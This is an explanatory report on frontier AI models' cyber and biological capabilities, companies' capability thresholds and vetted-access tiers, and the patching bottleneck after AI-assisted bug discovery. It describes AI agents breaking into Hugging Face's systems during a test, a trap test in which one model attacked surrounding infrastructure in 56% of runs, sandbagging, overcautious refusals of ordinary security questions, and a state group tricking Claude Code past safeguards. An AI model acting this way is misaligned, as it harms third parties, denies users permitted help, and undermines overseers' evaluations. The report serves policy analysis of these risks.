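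AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has some of the missing defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate zones, tight controls on administrators' accounts and automated protection on its machines. The designers planned no route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports results that AISI published on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research zone in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on the older range in the summer, failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra.

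The test conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. A set-up error placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The network was small and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

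Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, was more cautious in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, and so could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra seems to be better than Sol at getting through defences but little or no better at staying hidden, which is the skill AISI's ranges have tested least.

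AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Its range results show what a model can do alone, and they include no comparison group of people working without one. They do suggest that an attempt has become less expensive. A skilled team could presumably have broken into a network like Zero Energy before 2026, but hiring one would have cost more than $168.

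### An espionage campaign that used a product on general sale

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tricked the model into helping it target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The model also invented some login details and presented public information as secret.

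Outside experts doubted the 80–90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the campaign as a hybrid, with AI working under human direction. She said existing software could have achieved similar savings. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many parts of the account plausible but probably overstated, since state-backed groups have automated their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial, but it worried him that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

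The exact share of the work done by the model matters quite a lot for marginal risk, although Live Science concluded that it hardly matters. Suppose that staff time is the only limit on how many campaigns a group can run, and that each hour of the model's work replaces an hour of a person's. If the model does half the work, the same staff can run twice as many campaigns. At 80% they can run five times as many, and at 90% ten times. Mitrokotsa's objection applies to the second assumption. If ordinary scripts could have done much of what Claude did, the group already had most of the time saving before it used Claude.

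Anthropic's account shows that attackers have used a commercial model, with its safeguards on, against real organisations, and that some of those attacks worked. It doesn't show how much the model added, because nobody knows how many of the thirty targets the group would have breached without Claude.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model can carry out a cyberattack by running commands itself, but making a biological weapon takes lab work, which a chatbot can only advise on. High scores on written biology tests may therefore be weak evidence of what a beginner can do with the advice.

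Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

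The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

difference: 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

ratio: 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

People with the models succeeded slightly less often than people without them, but nine successes in total are far too few to show that the models lowered the chance of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a large drop in success, no effect, or a success rate more than two and a half times as high. If one more person had succeeded with the models and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23.

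The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. The trial therefore can't rule out a doubling, but it also gives no positive evidence of a gain on the main measure.

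Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated effect was to multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This analysis deserves less weight because they chose it after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, but other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. The same model's estimate for completing the whole core sequence was only 1.32, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the chain would overstate the effect. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, 1.32 would give 8.7%, or about two more successes per hundred novices. That increase would be trivial for most crimes but not for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because D is then enormous.

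The models seem to have helped most with getting started. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more of the model group than the internet group reached that stage. For molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

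The trial may understate today's danger, because the models are more than a year old and novices have since had more practice with AI. It may also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one project.

More worryingly, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Hong and colleagues' trial gives a reason to be careful with such claims. They had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI. A comparison group is needed to tell whether non-experts could have done the work without AI.

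### Experts with Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment was mostly about people who already know the science. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it had judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons.

The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three pairs without one outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders thought such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

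The result is striking, but the exercise was very small. Every pair had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists, and the time saved is the graders' estimate. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and a control group of three used only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the control group, but three people are a small baseline. In another trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

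Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work. Reviewers found that it favoured complicated designs over simpler ones more likely to succeed, made arithmetic errors, and continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. A novice will often miss errors that an expert might catch, which would explain why Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model.

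None of this contradicts Hong and colleagues, who tested older models on beginners' practical work, while Anthropic tested a newer model mostly on experts' plans. Anthropic's statement is a judgement drawn from many small studies, by a company that also sells controlled access to the model. The statement is somewhat more credible because it was awkward to admit on the day the company put the same weights on general sale.

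### From test results to public risk

Most of these tests measured models without their full safeguards, and the public gets the models with them. For Fable 5, Anthropic's results on the Firefox test (88.4% without safeguards, 8.8% for the fallback model, Opus 4.8) allow a rough estimate of the difference. If the classifiers caught the same share of attempts there as on ExploitBench, 99.3%, a Fable user would succeed about 9.4% of the time:

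(0.7% × 88.4%) + (99.3% × 8.8%) ≈ 9.4%

Nearly all of that comes from the weaker fallback model, and very little from requests that get past the classifiers. The estimate assumes that an attacker doesn't try to avoid detection, so it is closer to a lower bound than a prediction. GTG-1002 did try to avoid detection. Users can simply remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which AISI estimates are several months behind closed ones.

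Results for novices don't necessarily apply to experts either. There are far more novices, so even a small rise in their chance of success could matter. Experts are few, but they start with a higher chance of success and could do more damage. Marginal risk has to be estimated for each group and then added up, and the evidence is poor for both. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up those with existing expertise.

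In cyber, the groups are becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI systems to do the work, and no longer for their technical skill. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers.

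A capability also has to reach someone who wants to use it and can do everything else an attack requires. The main public evidence on this is developers' reports of misuse, and each developer sees only its own customers. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from the previous nine months, in which the attackers ranged from a suspected Russian espionage group to lone individuals. The company says that individuals sustained campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such campaigns are or how many would have happened anyway. There is even less evidence in biology. In an Associated Press story on the same report, carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but because the research was blocked, there is no way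 to know whether it would have worked.

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in that report involved Fable or the Mythos-class models. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's ordinary commercial models. The safeguards on the stronger models may have kept attackers out, or Anthropic may have missed some who got through. Fable had also been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended. But the ordinary models may also have been good enough for what these attackers wanted to do.

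## How do AI companies decide who may use which capabilities?

Before releasing a strong model, its developer has to decide how dangerous the model is and which customers to trust with it. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in roughly the same order. They test the model and compare the results with a capability threshold, a written description of a skill they consider dangerous. If the model crosses the threshold, they choose safeguards to match. They then set tiers of users, vet applicants for the higher tiers, monitor what those users do, and withdraw access from anyone who breaks the rules. Anthropic calls the link between threshold and safeguards an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the weights.

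### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can therefore help with many ordinary crimes, such as extorting money from a single hospital, without reaching a threshold, although OpenAI says its other safeguards cover lesser harms.

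OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. High means a model significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical means it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial transcription of an Anthropic system card, gives the wording of CB-1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records how Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026.

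| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Stronger security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
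| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (known weapons) | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights |
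| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | Functionally substitutes for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish | A further step up in safeguards |

OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry is close to CB-1. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This fixed baseline keeps OpenAI from approving a series of models because each looks harmless compared with the last. It also makes the comparison harder to run, because testers in 2026 can't easily limit a control group to 2021 tools.

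Small changes in a threshold's wording can matter a great deal. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since 26 May 2026, it has described a model that can substitute for the world's best specialists. Anthropic (2026) says the revision better tracks the threat of concern, and ConductAtlas notes that the company regards it as a clarification. The new wording appears to raise the threshold, because a model can help a good team enormously without replacing the field's leading scientists. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it said could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach CB-2. The model may also have fallen short under the old wording, but outsiders cannot easily check.

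A model may perform worse in a test than in real use, a tendency researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tells its evaluators either to work around this or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also says it can pause development even when its policy doesn't require a pause.

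### Astra and the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply its Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

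Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning the model might have seen the test's flaws during training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two zero-days. In a separate expert-led exercise, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control. Deciding whether such results meet the threshold still takes judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number.

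OpenAI also had to consider what the model might do without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that recognised the trap would have got the same score.

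The 2025 framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. On a strict reading, the halt should have started on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet concluded that Astra was Critical. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, decided when it applied and judged whether the safeguards met it.

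### OpenAI's programmes

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting programme based on identity and trust, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals went through an automated identity check, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and offered customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for cyber work. It also extended the programme to vetted US government bodies at all levels.

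The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Daybreak launched in May and added two access tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security tests and controlled research on vulnerabilities.

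According to OpenAI, by the end of November Blue customers got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but needed Red approval to get the same on GPT-6 Astra. The company had said in September that Blue users would get Astra's advanced abilities after the first testers, but this has taken longer than the announcement suggested. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can't apply for Red, and no purchase or contract guarantees access to either tier. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use, risk and potential to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

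OpenAI has applied the same idea to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model to which it also restricts access.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of Mythos Preview. When it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

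On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours the suppliers of widely used software, and a small clinic would benefit only when its suppliers fixed their products.

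In August Anthropic began using Claude Mythos 5 to help more defenders without vetting them all. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harm. Anthropic therefore let business customers use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never give Mythos instructions, so they can't ask it to write an exploit.

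The list of flaws is still dual-use, because a competent attacker who scanned someone else's code would learn where to look. Anthropic limits the product to code that the customer owns.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers. Defense Access is for security staff, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. Red Team Access is for penetration-testing firms and in-house teams that do the same work. Specialized Access is for the few who test systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to transfer money.

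Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and proof of recent work, such as a client reference. It must also confirm that it has security controls such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins.

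An applicant can meet these conditions and still be turned down. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists other grounds for caution, including the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes.

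### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also tie safeguards to written levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels" and requires a review of a model's safeguards before general release if the model reaches one. In April 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, only to selected organisations and researchers. Google was also among the first to get Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the two companies compete.

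Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a model gave significant uplift toward such an attack but did not uniquely enable it, Meta would keep the model inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose which risks to track.

The vetted tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic compare as follows.

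| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get | What the company monitors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments that do defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other general models | Signs of misuse across accounts; approval brings no exemption from data retention | OpenAI |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations that do advanced, authorised testing | Fewer refusals on the Astra models; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | As for Blue | OpenAI |
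| Defense Access | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks on tasks such as malware analysis and checking flaws | Stored traffic unless exempt; people review automated flags by default | Anthropic, with a target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams, up to 75 users | Permission for authorised break-ins and exploit development as well | As for Defense Access | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
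| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems, up to 25 users | Permission for the riskiest authorised tests as well | As for Defense Access | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

### One request, two accounts

Suppose an engineer at a retailer learns that the company's website may be running a vulnerable version of React Server Components, a tool for building web pages. The flaw became public in December 2025 and lets an outsider run commands on the server. The engineer asks for a working exploit to test the site. OpenAI used this flaw to show how GPT-5.5 answers people with and without trusted access.

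When someone with an ordinary account asks for prohibited cyber help, the first safeguard is the model's training to refuse. Other safeguards screen the answer as the model writes it. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that with GPT-5.6, OpenAI may also hold back a high-risk answer until a more capable model has reviewed it.

OpenAI might then tell the engineer that it has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, and invite them to rephrase the request or join the vetted programme. Or GPT-5.5 might decline to write the exploit and offer a tool that checks which version the site is running, or rules for spotting attacks in the site's logs. The version check may well be enough for this engineer, but it would be less useful to someone who had to prove to a sceptical manager that the flaw was exploitable.

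OpenAI can also pass the request to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, and affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining Trusted Access. The company planned to check single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, which would be fairer to someone who asked one suspicious-looking question. But OpenAI still looks for patterns of misuse across accounts, so a question that looks harmless by itself may look worse after many similar ones.

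To get a vetted individual account, the engineer needs a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. OpenAI requires the key to be a separate device that holds a login secret nobody can copy, so a thief with only the password can't get in. If an applicant fails the identity check, support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

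Once approved, the engineer has to switch Daybreak on, because it is off by default. In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-5.5 with trusted access built a vulnerable practice server and wrote the code to attack it. OpenAI may still block or reroute a request that looks offensive or ambiguous. The safeguards also depend on the model, so an engineer with only Blue approval who switched to Astra would be back under the standard ones.

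At Anthropic, the same request falls close to the line between two tiers. Defense Access covers validating a flaw, while exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. The engineer wants an exploit in order to validate a flaw, so the ambiguity that made the request hard to judge also makes it hard to assign to a tier.

Approved users can also lose access. An individual Daybreak user who turns off the extra security or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval, and may have to repeat the identity check and apply again. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation exceeds its limit on higher-tier users, all its API workspaces lose vetted access until it is back within the limit.

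### Blocked defenders and served attackers

A company can make two kinds of error here: it can block a defender or serve an attacker. With a given set of safeguards, fewer errors of one kind usually mean more of the other. Let p be the chance that the person making a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious request, and C the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing makes sense when

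p × H > (1 − p) × C

In a hypothetical case, answering a malicious user causes $1 million in harm, and refusing an honest user loses $100 in benefit. The company should then refuse whenever the chance that a user is malicious is above about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 unvetted people who ask for a certain exploit is malicious, but only 1 in 20,000 vetted people is, the company should refuse the unvetted group and answer the vetted one, even though 999 of every 1,000 people it refuses are honest.

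Now suppose a stronger model raises H to $10 million. The cut-off falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the company should refuse the vetted group as well, or vet it more strictly. OpenAI does roughly this with Daybreak Blue customers, who get fewer refusals on Sol but not on Astra. In practice nobody knows p or H precisely. The company also bears only part of either harm, since an attack mostly hurts the public and a refusal mostly hurts the customer.

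Users complained that Fable 5 refused ordinary security questions. Anthropic had expected some of this. A week before the launch, the company wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for general access to Mythos-level abilities, that as far as it knew no other developer did either, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. It then released Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked dual-use cyber work, so it seems to have chosen strength over precision. Blocks later fell by 55%, which suggests that many of the early ones were unnecessary, if Anthropic is right that protection is as strong as before.

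False alarms do more damage when software uses the model without a person watching. Fried reported that if Astra's safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review it, but a task sent through the API stops. A company that had built an automatic security scanner on Astra could lose a long job to a false alarm.

Vetting can exclude legitimate users and admit malicious ones. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks, removed some people's access to Daybreak Blue, apologised and asked them to apply again. Anthropic's evidence rules may exclude a skilled tester who set up a firm six months ago, while a criminal group could set up a front company and wait a year before applying. Even a very short list of users doesn't fully prevent unauthorised access, as some people used Mythos without permission while Anthropic was limiting it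 to selected organisations.

### Broad access or slower extension

OpenAI has argued for giving defenders broad access to advanced capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the principle as democratised access, in which objective criteria such as identity checks determine who qualifies. OpenAI aims to reach legitimate defenders of every size, including those a company might overlook if it chose partners by hand. It also expects to learn from each release and improve its safeguards.

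Anthropic argued that it should go more slowly because it lacked the safeguards to go faster, and because a head start would let the most important defenders repair their software before attackers had similar models. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards.

That forecast can support both careful vetting and faster access. If attackers will soon have equivalent models, careless vetting that gave some of them access early would waste the defenders' head start. But a short head start is also a reason to hurry, because defenders who get the model too late gain nothing from it. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, it had given access to about 200 organisations, less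 than 0.2% of that number.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well identity checks and account monitoring separate defenders from attackers. If they work well, Anthropic's slower approach left many defenders waiting for little benefit, and if they don't, OpenAI's approach gives attackers a tool they would otherwise have had to wait for. Neither company has published the error rates that would settle this, such as how many approved users it later removed for misuse.

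The two companies' practices have become more similar. Both now check the identity of individuals, reserve permission for offensive work mainly for organisations, and bar customers from reselling their vetted access. On their strongest models, they have partly swapped positions on access for individuals. Anthropic now lets an independent researcher with a paid plan apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and aims to decide within two days. An individual with Daybreak Blue still gets Astra with the same safeguards as everyone else. The comparison isn't exact, since Defense Access doesn't cover exploit development and neither company has published tests of how much its vetted tiers allow on these newest models.

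## Does giving defenders first access make the public safer?

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. For the public to benefit, a defender with the model has to find a flaw, someone has to confirm it and write a fix, and the people who run the software have to install that fix, all before attackers get a comparable model. The head start doesn't help anyone whose machine still has the flaw by then.

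The argument also applies only to capabilities that attackers don't already have. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and apps, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that other frontier models found a fair number of the same bugs but fell short at combining them into a working attack. Models on general sale could already find those bugs, so early access mostly helped Cloudflare learn which of them were dangerous.

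### When more discovery favours the defender

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to it when both sides invest more. They modelled a system with N undiscovered flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it too, so

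expected zero-days for the attacker = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a system has 1,000 flaws and an attacker and a defender each independently find 100, the attacker is left with about 90 that the defender hasn't found, because the two sets hardly overlap. If each finds 500, the attacker is left with about 250. If each finds 900, the number falls back to about 90, because the defender has found nearly everything the attacker has. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defensive line has gaps until there are enough troops to fill it.

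A head start could let defenders skip the dangerous middle of that curve. Suppose defenders have found 900 vulnerabilities while attackers, using older tools, have found only 100. The attackers then hold about 10 zero-days. When they too have found 900, they hold 90, so they never reach the 250 they would have held at the middle of the curve.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions and still found the same pattern. The defender does better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, as they plausibly would when both use similar AI models.

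For Glasswing, the more serious simplification is that the model treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. A small change to the formula puts patching back in. Let q be the share of the defender's discoveries that users have actually closed by the time the attacker arrives:

open flaws known to the attacker = A × (N − q × D) ÷ N

If each side finds 900 flaws, the attacker has 90 usable flaws when q is 100%, 495 when it is 50%, and 819 when it is 10%. When both sides find x flaws, the attacker's total is x − qx²/N, which peaks at x = N/(2q). If q is below one half, that peak lies beyond N, so the total keeps rising until x reaches N. On these assumptions, better discovery on both sides keeps helping the attacker as long as users close fewer than half of the known flaws in time.

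### What the partners found

The browser Firefox is the strongest example of first access helping defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla has staff to write fixes, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most users didn't need to do anything to get them.

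Mozilla argues that a program like Firefox has a finite number of defects and that defenders can now find them all. This optimistic conclusion fits the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert labour looking for a single bug, while defenders had to cover the whole program. If a machine can find every bug that a human can, that labour gives attackers much less of an advantage. But Mozilla warns that code written by AI could become too complicated for people to follow.

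The totals for other partners are large but harder to interpret. In May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical.

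Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches, or only about 7 for every 100 flaws. One patch can close several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be higher. The figures come from just 33 organisations, which reported their own results. Anthropic extrapolated from that group to claim that the true impact is at least five times as large.

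Epoch AI found some outside support in public records. The number of flaws published by 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, rose sharply. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise, but that other causes may have contributed.

The supply of flaws also doesn't seem to be running out yet. In October, Anthropic said that a newer, unreleased research model had built working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. For Chrome, it combined four flaws to escape the browser's protections. The Chrome work led to 62 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, all rated high or critical, although Google had had access to Mythos Preview since April. The makers had fixed the flaws before Anthropic published, but Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*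 points out that nobody has independently repeated the tests. If the claim is right, N in the formula isn't a fixed number. Mozilla may be correct that defects are finite, but each stronger model can find more of them, so defenders have to search again.

### The patching bottleneck

By May, Anthropic had concluded that the limit was now how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, and no longer how hard the flaws were to find. In its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, for example, Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of its findings were serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75.

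Each step takes skilled work. A reviewer reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. Maintainers were already receiving floods of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic said serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only bugs that have already been fixed, which tend to be the easy ones, so it can look quick even though 530 reports had led to just 75 patches.

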